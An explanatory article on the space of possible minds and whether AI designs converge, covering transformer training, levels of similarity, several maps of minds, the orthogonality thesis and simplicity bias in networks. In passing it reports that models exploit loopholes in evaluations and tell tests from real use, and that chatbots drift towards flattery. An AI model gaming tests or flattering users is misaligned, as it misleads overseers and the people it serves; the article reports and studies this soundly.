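# The space of possible minds and whether AI research paradigms converge on similar designs

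## What are a possible mind, a research paradigm and a converging design?

The space of possible minds is the collection of all minds that could exist, arranged by chosen features so that similar minds lie close together. A mind here is any system that takes in information, learns or reasons, and acts on the result. It need not be conscious, so a crow, a person and a chess program all count. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the attempt to describe this space to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Human minds fill very little of the space, and LessWrong's *Mind design space*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes them as a tiny dot. They share senses, emotions and the use of language because the same pressures shaped them in the same ancestral environment.

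AI research adds new points to this space. People disagree about whether those points are spreading out or drawing together, partly because they mean different things by "a similar design" and draw different conclusions when they find one.

### How developers build a language model

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from one system, Olmo 3, which is a family of language models. The Allen Institute for AI released the models in late 2025 with their data, code and intermediate versions, which is more than commercial developers usually publish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step of building them.

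An architecture is the part of a system's design that stays fixed while the system learns. Olmo 3 is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units (neurons) joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, that training adjusts. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights. Olmo 3 uses an architecture called the transformer, as do most leading general-purpose models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The distinguishing feature of a transformer is attention, a mechanism that determines which other pieces of a text are relevant to each piece.

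A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to improve. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the objective is accuracy in predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, training maximises

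L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token that really stands at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for all the weights. A token to which the network gave probability 0.9 adds −0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds −2.30, so L rises as probability moves onto the right tokens. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for each batch of text, which small change to every weight would raise L, and makes that change. No human needs to label anything.

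The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained in this way on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web text, other crawled sources and scientific papers. Two shorter stages followed, the first on text chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. They produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

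Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developers first train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, where the objective is to earn reward rather than predict text. For tasks with checkable answers, the model produces several answers to the same problem and a program gives each one a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Post-training took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues put the whole run at 56 days, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

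During training, the network develops representations without anyone designing them. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers and passes that list to the next layer. In networks that process images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to combinations of edges, such as faces.

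A research paradigm is a shared approach to building AI that includes a type of system, a way of training it and a view of what counts as progress. Olmo 3 belongs to the paradigm of large pretrained networks, in which progress means higher scores from more data, more computation and better training. In the older symbolic paradigm, people wrote the rules by hand, and progress meant better rules. A paradigm can also change its emphasis without being replaced. Until recently, most gains came from larger models and longer pretraining. Since the start of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

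### Four levels at which designs can be alike

To check whether two systems are alike, we first have to specify in what respect. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point about forecasts that AI systems will be homogeneous. Systems can be alike at four distinct levels.

1. Architecture and learning method. Two systems are alike here if they have the same plan and the same kind of training. One can read this off the documentation without running either system. The popular language models are very much alike at this level; van Duijn and colleagues describe them as transformers with small differences between components, some of which exist to suit a particular company's chips.
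2. Representation. Here one runs both systems on the same inputs and compares the internal activity. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set this out as a comparison of tables: N inputs passing through a layer of D neurons give N rows and D columns of numbers. Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, most measures ignore the order of the columns.
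3. Behaviour. The comparison is between outputs: whether the systems give the same answers, and make the same mistakes, on the same inputs.
4. Goals. These are the outcomes that a system steers towards, including in situations it has not met before. No table of activity or answers settles the matter directly.

A system's goals can differ from its training objective. If training rewards code that passes a set of tests, a model that writes correct code and one that exploits a gap in the tests earn the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. The same behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that two systems share the same goals.

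The two Olmo 3 assistants, Think and Instruct, are alike in architecture but clearly different in behaviour. Both come from the same kind of base model, but Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly.

The opposite case, in which two systems behave the same but differ internally, is harder to demonstrate, because nobody can list everything a language model would output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using networks so small that one picture shows their entire behaviour. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it over every pixel draws an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. A second network learned to draw the same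 skull by gradient descent. The two networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight makes the skull's mouth open smoothly. In the trained network, changing a single weight mostly spoils the picture, because the network handles what should be one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces.

That difference becomes visible when the networks are trained further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, first tested this on the V-shaped curve y = |x|. They built some networks by hand so that a single mechanism produced both halves of the V, and let others learn the curve by gradient descent. Then they retrained every network on positive x only, towards a steeper or flatter slope and back again over many cycles, and checked how well it still reproduced the curve for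 negative x. The hand-built networks did much better, and a similar experiment on Picbreeder images gave the same result. The advantage depends on changes that suit the network's structure, and too large a jump in slope damages hand-built networks as well.

These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that large language models have the same internal disorder is unconfirmed. But one counterexample is enough to show that matching outputs don't guarantee matching representations. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. They also caution that two models may agree on a given set of inputs merely because those inputs were easy, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

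### Three causes of similarity

If two systems turn out alike at some level, the problem may have one good solution that anyone who works at it long enough will find, much as Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus. The systems may instead share ancestors, or one developer may have copied the other. The finished systems can look the same in all three cases.

Language models commonly share ancestry through their training data, through training examples written by other models, or through inherited weights. Ettinger and colleagues write that their pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes, and many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Developers also use large "teacher" models to write training examples for new ones, a practice known as distillation, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable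 models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) documents that the developers started Solar Open 2, a language model with 250 billion parameters, from its predecessor's weights. Because the architecture changed, they could reuse only 5.69 billion parameters, about 2% of the total, and the model had to learn the rest from scratch. The developers later trained twelve specialist models and distilled them all into the final one.

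A design can be copied without this kind of inheritance. A developer who reads about a method in a paper and programs it from scratch reuses neither weights nor data but ends up with the same design. The transformer spread largely in this way after researchers at Google described it in 2017. Copying a system at one level also doesn't necessarily copy it at the others. The two skull networks produce the same picture because Kumar and colleagues trained the second to match the first, but the second did not acquire the first's representation. To pass on the representation, Lehman and Stanley had to add it to the training objective.

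An independent project shares no data, code or parent models with existing systems, and its developers have not read about them. Ancestry and copying therefore cannot explain why it would arrive at the same design. Chance aside, only the problem itself can, so only the problem gives a reason to predict that it will. That prediction applies only if the project faces the same problem, with a similar objective and similar data and hardware, since a design that is best for today's chips may not be best for others.

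In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses ATP synthase to illustrate similarity by descent. The enzyme has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it that almost any mutation breaks something. Its presence in both humans and petunias is not evidence that life with a separate origin would have it too.

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures as evidence of a general sequence of social development. Francis Galton objected that cultures may resemble one another because they borrowed a custom or inherited it from a common source, so the 350 cases could not be counted as independent evidence. If every pair among n cases has correlation d, the n cases provide as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)d) independent cases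 would. Ten language models with an assumed correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent cases.

The wide adoption of a design is still some evidence of its quality, because developers copy what works, often after trying alternatives. But they try those alternatives on much the same chips, data and benchmarks as everyone else, and hundreds of developers adopting a design is much weaker evidence than hundreds discovering it independently.

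### Similarity and convergence

Convergence is growing similarity between systems in some stated respect, either over time or as capability increases. Showing it requires measuring that respect in the same way at two or more dates or levels of capability, and finding that the difference has shrunk. A single measurement is not enough, because systems can be converging while still very different, or diverging while still similar. Think and Instruct, for example, resemble each other in most ways but have diverged, because post-training made copies of one base model less alike.

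It also matters which systems are compared. If developers abandon unusual designs, the remaining designs are more similar on average, even though none has become more like another. The field has still changed, but this gives less reason to expect a newcomer to change its design in the same direction than if several projects had done so independently.

We can't tell where a trend will end, even if we measure it well. If the distance between systems falls from 10 to 6, then to 4 and to 3, each drop is half the one before, and if that pattern continues, the distance will approach 2 rather than zero. A whole field can also change course. A passage from the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, quoted by Kumar and colleagues, describes how language processing moved from word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, to recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward,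 and then to pretrained recurrent or transformer models. Someone who saw researchers gather around recurrent networks and expected the trend to continue would have predicted the wrong architecture.

The transformer is also changing. In Solar Open 2, only one layer in four uses ordinary attention, which compares each token with all the others. The rest use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a running summary. This helps the model handle inputs of up to a million tokens. Such a hybrid could count as a variant of the transformer or as the start of a departure from it, depending on which features are used to measure distance. Anyone mapping the space of possible minds has to make the same choice.

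## How can the space of possible minds be mapped?

Mapping the space of possible minds requires choosing features as axes, finding a way to place a system on each axis, and deciding how to measure the distance between two positions. Proposed maps use very different axes because they were made for different purposes, and few of them define a measure of distance.

### Lists of capacities

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), Aaron Sloman argued that researchers should study how behaving systems resemble and differ from one another instead of dividing the universe into minds and non-minds. Yampolskiy reports that Sloman saw many discontinuities in this space, rather than a smooth gradation or a single line between having a mind and lacking one. For example, a memory can grow gradually, but a system that postpones a goal needs somewhere to store it, and it either has such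 a store or it doesn't.

Sloman proposed surveying what different systems can do and then explaining those capacities by comparing virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine described by what its parts do, whatever they are made of, so a chess program is the same virtual machine on two makes of computer. Sloman's axes are properties of such machines. Yampolskiy lists fifteen of them, including whether a system works serially or in parallel and whether it can model others, reprogram itself or delay its goals. Fourteen are either-or contrasts, which would allow 16,384 combinations if they combined freely.

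Two minds are near each other on this map if they share most of these properties. The number of properties on which they differ is a poor measure of distance, because it gives the ability to move about as much weight as self-awareness. The list is better suited to finding out which capacities occur together and which designs account for them. Sloman later added a second space, of requirements that a design might have to meet, and observed that more than one design can generally meet the same set of requirements. If so, two teams working on the same problem needn't end up with the same design.

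Ivan Havel, a Czech computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. An axis would have a numerical scale if the ability can be measured, a ranking if people can only judge "better" or "worse", and a yes or no otherwise. Nobody could fill in such a map, but José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked on a practical version, most fully in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He describes a system by a profile of its abilities, each measured by the difficulty of the hardest tasks the system can solve. Two systems with similar profiles count as near each other even if they work differently inside, and a system's profile helps predict which new tasks it can do.

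Mapping the space of possible minds is difficult because fair tests are hard to find. Yampolskiy points out that no universal test of intelligence exists and that IQ tests and similar measures are heavily biased against non-human minds. For example, a crow can't show how well it plans on a test with written instructions.

### Every mind as a program

Yampolskiy's own approach represents minds as whole numbers instead of listing their features. He assumes that a computer could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. Every mind is then equivalent to a program that behaves intelligently if it has a suitable body, real or simulated. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which is also a whole number in binary notation. Minds are therefore countable, meaning that one could in principle put them all in a numbered list.

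Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds. He counts two minds as different if they differ in a single piece of knowledge, so copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1 produces a new mind. Repeating this gives an infinite series. He reaches the same result with delays, where one mind pauses for a nanosecond after every step of computation, the next for two nanoseconds, and so on.

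A computer could try to list every possible mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds. But Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on each check, though the cut-off would be arbitrary.

The starting assumption is also open to doubt. Yampolskiy derives it from materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, but a physical process could depend on continuously varying quantities that no finite program can reproduce exactly. In that case, the set of possible minds might not be countable.

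The main problem with using the numbering as a map is that it ignores similarity. Changing a digit near the front of a long program moves it very far along the number line, even if the digit is in a part that never runs. Changing the last digit moves the program only one place, but may stop it working. Both proofs of infinity also rely on near-duplicates, so they show that there are many minds but not that minds are varied. The proofs are therefore no help in checking the proportions of Yudkowsky's map, which shows all humans as a tiny circle on a huge sheet.

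According to Yampolskiy, two minds understand each other if they give similar outputs for the same inputs, for instance if they continue a number sequence in the same way. The share of inputs on which two systems disagree could therefore serve as a distance between their behaviours, although the result would depend on the choice of inputs.

### Human-likeness and consciousness

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2025) maps possible minds on only two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick goes at the bottom of both scales, and animals such as bees, octopuses and cats lie further up. Shanahan calls the empty region of high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness the void of inscrutability.

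Shanahan leaves this region empty for a reason drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Words such as "conscious" get their meaning from the way people use them about one another in a shared world, and only public things, meaning behaviour and mechanism, can guide their use. Shanahan argues that if something behaved in ways as complex as a human society but nobody could make any sense of it, the concept of consciousness would not apply to it, even in some form closed to us. If it belongs on the map at all, it belongs beside the brick.

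An unfamiliar being gets out of that corner if it is possible to encounter it, which Shanahan (2024) explains with two cases in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*. To encounter an octopus, a diver puts on a wetsuit, follows it around and offers it new objects. A featureless white cube from the Moon would be harder to encounter. Scientists might discover that the heat inside it comes from a computation, that the computation simulates a world with an agent in it, and that they can insert an object into that world and control it. They could then engage with the agent as the diver does with the octopus, and begin to ask whether it is conscious.

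A philosopher who follows Thomas Nagel would reject this argument. Nagel held that there may be facts about experience that human concepts can't reach, in which case the void might contain many minds that we can't recognise. The diagram shows the void as empty because of a view about language, not because anyone has searched it. Shanahan calls the diagram's purpose "purely rhetorical".

The single axis for consciousness is a further weakness. In an earlier talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) expected aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans to occur separately in AI. A system might be aware of its surroundings without feeling emotion or being able to suffer, and no single position on the axis would express that. The plane helps people think about how they should talk about and treat unfamiliar beings, but it isn't precise enough to compare two designs.

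### The pressure that shaped a mind

In his 2025 blog post *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sorts minds by the process that optimised them. Natural selection shaped animals in a dangerous physical world where failing at any one of many tasks could mean death. He says this gave them drives for self-preservation and status, a large investment in social life, and general competence. Language models are shaped by pretraining on human text, then by reinforcement learning and, increasingly, by companies selecting versions that keep users coming back, which encourages flattery. Failing at one odd task, such as counting the letters in a word, doesn't eliminate a language model, so its abilities are more uneven than an animal's.

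Karpathy grants that animals and language models also differ in material, in learning algorithm and in how they run. He puts the optimisation pressure first because he thinks it determines where each kind of mind ends up in the long run. He also notes that human text carries the products of animal intelligence into the language model, so the two kinds of mind aren't wholly separate.

Someone with this map can make predictions about a system from its training alone, and expect designs to become more similar when their developers adopt the same objectives. But the post contains no measurements, and similar pressure doesn't guarantee a similar mind, since systems with different goals can earn the same reward.

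### Morphospaces

When biologists can't agree on a definition, they can collect a wide range of examples, arrange them along a few dimensions, and study where the examples cluster and where there are none. The result is called a morphospace. In a classic example from the 1960s, David Raup described coiled shells by a few numbers, such as how fast the spiral widens. This let him draw shells that no animal has ever grown and ask why none has.

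In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply the method to cognition, which they treat as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They build three spaces.

The first map covers basal cognition, meaning cognition without neurons. Its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. It includes bacteria, single-celled organisms, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small moving constructs that researchers build from living cells. It also includes hybrids, such as a slime mould in a maze. On an open surface the mould spreads irregularly, but in a maze with food at several points it ends up connecting them by short paths. The walls restrict where the mould can grow but contain no information about the solution. Within those limits, the mould forms the paths by reinforcing well-used tubes, as it ordinarily does, so Solé and colleagues credit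 the result to the mould and maze together.

The second space covers animals with nervous systems and artificial agents, and its axes are agency, computational complexity and interaction between agents. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interaction. Honeybees, which learn and remember more as individuals, rank higher on agency. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a wide gap between them and the animals.

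That gap depends on what "agency" means. Solé and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment so as to keep itself in existence as an organised whole. They also give a formula. Let V measure how far a system in state x and environment E is from breakdown, such as starvation or irreparable damage, and let π be the policy by which it chooses its actions. Over a period T,

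J(π) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ V(x, E) dt

A = |∂J/∂π|

J is the system's expected viability added up over the period, and agency A is how much J changes when the policy changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that J is 80 for a mouse that runs from cats and 10 for one that ignores them. The mouse's choices strongly affect its survival, so its agency is high. A chess program on a server has the same J whether it plays well or badly, so its agency is close to zero.

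Much of the gap follows from this definition. People can copy, pause or restart an artificial system without loss to it, and that alone keeps its score low. A program that planned and carried out a year-long project would still score low if its survival didn't depend on the outcome. Someone who defined agency as the ability to pursue goals in many environments would draw a narrower gap. But even on the stricter definition, machines don't have to have low agency. Solé and colleagues cite the homeostat, a device by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Whenever it left its viable range, it rewired itself at random until it was stable again.

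Each point in the third space is a pair made up of a human and an AI system. In the text, the axes are the AI system's cognitive complexity, the human's control over the interaction, and the depth of exchange between them. The diagram's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of human control. The difference matters because a very capable person can still lose control of the interaction. A person with a robot vacuum cleaner or an early chatbot keeps control and exchanges little with it. Someone who collaborates with a large language model has a more complex partner. In the region Solé and colleagues call "humanbot", the human and the AI system are tightly coupled but human control has weakened. This can happen when an isolated person becomes attached to a chatbot that always agrees, and mistakes then grow instead of being corrected.

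Large parts of all three spaces are empty, and there are at least three explanations for an empty region.

- The combination may be impossible, because it would break physical or chemical limits or fall apart as soon as it existed.
- It may be possible but out of evolution's reach. Evolution can only build on what already survives, so it can't cross a stretch of designs that don't work in order to get to a good one on the far side.
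- It may be both possible and reachable, but nobody has tried it yet.

Solé and colleagues say that the empty regions in their space of basal cognition do not indicate impossible forms. They attribute these gaps to historical accident and the habit of building with familiar materials and methods. In their general discussion, they put more weight on deep constraints and trade-offs. Both explanations may be right, since different regions can be empty for different reasons. A region may also look empty because the people who drew the map left out the systems that would have filled it.

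A working example proves that a region is possible. In the third space, the region of high cognitive complexity and rich conversation was almost empty until language models arrived, so the gap did not reflect a law of nature. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, since they may only reflect poor tools. For instance, researchers have coupled living nerve cells to robot bodies, and these hybrids remain limited, but the reason could be that cultured nerve cells are fragile and hard to scale up. Showing that a region is impossible would require an argument from physics or mathematics.

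Solé and colleagues say that positions in their space of minds are relative to one another and that the space has no metric, so they can't calculate the distance between two minds as Raup could between two shells. Their space shows that a honeybee colony has more individual agency than an ant colony, but not how much more. This is a serious limitation for claims about convergence. Suppose two systems stand at 1 and 4 on an axis, and their successors stand at 7 and 9. The gap has shrunk from 3 to 2. But if only the order of the positions is meaningful, squaring them is equally valid because it leaves the order unchanged. The gap then grows from 15 to 32, so the systems have diverged. We can be sure that the systems have converged only if both successors fall between the two original systems, because then the gap shrinks on every scale that keeps the order.

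Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues had earlier tried to quantify such axes in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*. They compared organisms and machines by their autonomic, computational and social complexity, and drew on information theory for the measures.

### Five minds on two maps

The choice of axes can change which minds are neighbours. The table compares a crow, an octopus, a chess program, a language model and an emulated human brain. The last of these, which nobody has built, is a program that simulates one person's brain closely enough to think as that person would. The first two columns of ratings use the axes of Shanahan's plane, and the other three use those of the neural space of Solé and colleagues. Shanahan discusses the octopus and the language model, and Solé and colleagues rate artificial systems as a group. The remaining entries are inferences from their definitions, and several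 are debatable.

| Mind | Human-likeness | Capacity for consciousness | Agency | Interaction with other agents | Computational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Medium | Medium to high | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Octopus | Lower than the crow | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Chess program | Very low | None | Low | Low | High |
| Language model | High in language, low otherwise | Unsettled | Low | Low | High |
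| Emulated human brain | Very high | High | Low, if others can pause and copy it | Low, if it runs alone | High |

On Shanahan's plane, the emulated brain sits next to living humans. Of the other four examples, the crow and octopus are closest to it. He argues that an uploaded mind is not an example of disembodied consciousness, because someone could download it again and meet it. The chess program is lower down, beside the brick. The language model is hard to place. Shanahan puts it at the edge of the void because it uses language like a human but shares neither our biology nor any kind of body with us.

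The emulated brain moves close to the chess program and the language model on Solé and colleagues' map. Its owners can stop it, copy it and restore it from a backup, so its survival hardly depends on what it does. The crow and the octopus stay close in agency but separate on the interaction axis, because crows live in social groups and octopuses mostly live alone.

The emulated brain's position on the map can also change without any change to its program. Its agency would rise towards that of the crow if it were in a robot that had to find its own electricity and it no longer had backups. A position on this map therefore depends on a system's circumstances as well as its program, and two systems could appear to converge because their owners had begun to treat them alike. Karpathy's sorting would put the emulated brain with the animals in either case, since natural selection shaped the brain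 it copies.

### What a test of convergence needs

A map can show whether AI designs are converging only if it is fine enough to tell AI systems apart. Shanahan's plane and the neural space of Solé and colleagues cover everything from insects to machines, and at that scale two rival language models occupy practically the same point, so they could become more or less alike without visibly moving. A useful map would spread out the systems being compared and put architecture, representation, behaviour and goals on separate axes, so that growing similarity in one didn't hide growing difference in another.

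The axes also need scales on which equal differences mean the same thing at both ends. Otherwise, squaring the values on an axis can make convergence look like divergence. If there are several axes, someone has to decide how much each one counts towards the total distance, and that decision determines whether the emulated brain is close to a crow or to a chess program. It is best to fix the weights before looking at the data, and then to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights.

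The measurements also need to leave room for scores to rise as systems improve. If a test has a maximum score, all strong systems eventually reach it, and their measured profiles converge even if the systems keep diverging in ways the test doesn't cover. When a system's position on a dimension depends on circumstances, as it does for agency, researchers have to compare systems under the same circumstances.

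Hernández-Orallo's ability profiles come closest to meeting these conditions because they start from measurement, but they describe only behaviour. Researchers could adapt Sloman's list to architectures by replacing its broad contrasts with the choices AI developers make, such as the kind of attention a network uses. Goals are the hardest to map because there is no agreed way to measure them yet.

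## Does the size of the space show that AI minds will be alien?

Some people argue that because human minds occupy only a small part of a huge space of possible minds, an artificial mind will be far from ours. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument of this kind in 2008, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, the essay with the ATP synthase example. His argument has four steps.

1. Human minds are very alike. We are a sexually reproducing species, and Yudkowsky holds that members of such a species can't differ much in design.
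2. The space of minds in general is vastly larger. Yudkowsky draws humans as a dot inside a region of enhanced humans, which lies inside a region of everything those could grow into, which lies inside the region of all minds.
3. "Artificial intelligence" covers almost all of that last region. Yudkowsky compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.
4. We can therefore infer little about an AI from what we know of humans, or about one AI from another. Two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

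Yudkowsky adds that a trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds. Any one of them could disprove a claim that they all have some property, or prove a claim that at least one does.

People draw two conclusions from the size of the space of possible minds, and the two need very different support. The more modest one is that we shouldn't claim that all minds do something, or that none do. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion, and he thinks people miss it because they ask what they would do in the mind's place. It doesn't depend on how likely any kind of mind is, since one possible counterexample refutes a claim about all minds. A few universal claims are still safe because mathematics guarantees them. For example, no mind that runs as a program can get around Rice's theorem.

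The size of the space does not by itself support the strong conclusion that the AIs people actually build will be alien, with goals and ways of thinking unlike ours, because nobody picks an AI design at random. The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry on the subject leans towards that conclusion when it says we can't expect "a random alien or AI" to share the traits our ancestors' environment gave us. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, one reader pointed out that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a small set of AIs in the near future, though that set might still be spread widely. Another wrote that the chance of a particular kind of mind existing has almost nothing to do with its share of the space, because people build either what they aimed for or something close to it.

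Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of the strong conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticising the book, they hold that AIs trained by methods like today's will be "fundamentally alien entities" with preferences very different from ours. They support this with an analogy to evolution, so they don't rely only on the size of the space.

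### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about goals, known as the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, an extremely intelligent system could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

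The words "nearly any" allow exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent mind might not discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Beliefs may not motivate anyone without a desire, as David Hume thought. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. A mind could also be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around this preference.

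The thesis is about what is logically possible, not which goals are likely. Bostrom warns in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. He made it before the era of large language models, whose developers don't write a final goal into the system.

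### From size to probability

To get from "most possible minds are alien" to "the next AI will probably be alien", we need a probability for each mind. Let p(m) be the probability that a given development process produces mind m. The probability of ending up in a region A is then

P(A) = Σ p(m), summed over every mind m in A

The chance that a mind belongs to a particular group equals that group's share of the space only if every mind is equally probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and ten are humanlike. With equal probabilities, the chance of a humanlike mind is 1%. If each humanlike design is 100 times as probable as each of the others, the chance rises to about 50%, even though the space is the same size.

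When we know nothing about the process, we can assign equal probabilities in more than one way, so doing so isn't automatically neutral. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than the triangle's side depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

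One commenter on the post replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, since friendly minds would occupy a tiny share of the space under almost any measure that doesn't have human values built into it. The post's author answered that a vanishingly small share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse may code for legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that keeps producing legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a process that keeps producing AIs that don't kill us.

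Training is also a selection process. It changes a particular set of starting weights in small steps, so the result depends on those weights and the direction of the steps. *Counting arguments and AI*, a blog post, compares counting arguments about AI with creationist calculations that treat every protein as a fresh draw from all possible proteins. Evolution reuses and modifies existing proteins, which is why the ones we use to see red and green are about 96% similar.

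### The bias towards simple functions

Researchers can measure how uneven the probabilities of different functions are in small neural networks. A function here is the complete list of a network's outputs for every possible input. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

The smallest useful example is a perceptron, a network with a single output neuron. This one has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight for each input. It outputs 1 if the weights of the inputs that are 1 add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. If both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, both are negative a quarter of the time, and the network then outputs 0 whatever the input. There are 16 functions on two inputs, so picking one uniformly at random would give "always 0" only 1/16 of the time. The perceptron can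 produce just six of the 16. "Always 0" and "1 if any input is 1" have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other four have 1/8 each.

The imbalance grows quickly as inputs are added. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a perceptron of this kind with n inputs gives the all-zero function with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With seven inputs that is 1 in 128, while choosing uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸ functions would give it about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

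In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found the same pattern in a larger network. It had two hidden layers and could express almost all of those 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could describe their outputs briefly. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

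This bias helps explain why networks perform well on new data, but it has to be strong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other half. Ordinary networks did well when the target function was simple. The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, and the networks did much worse, although the simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

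This is because the number of functions also matters. Functions whose shortest description is K bits long number roughly 2ᴷ, so there are about 1,000 times as many at K = 20 as at K = 10. If each function at K = 20 is 1,000 times less probable than each one at K = 10, the two effects cancel. If each is only 32 times less probable, the K = 20 group as a whole is still about 32 times more likely to turn up. Similarly, even if training mildly favoured humanlike minds, an alien mind would still be the more likely result if alien minds outnumbered humanlike ones by a larger factor. So we need to know both how many possible minds of each kind there are and how strongly training favours each kind.

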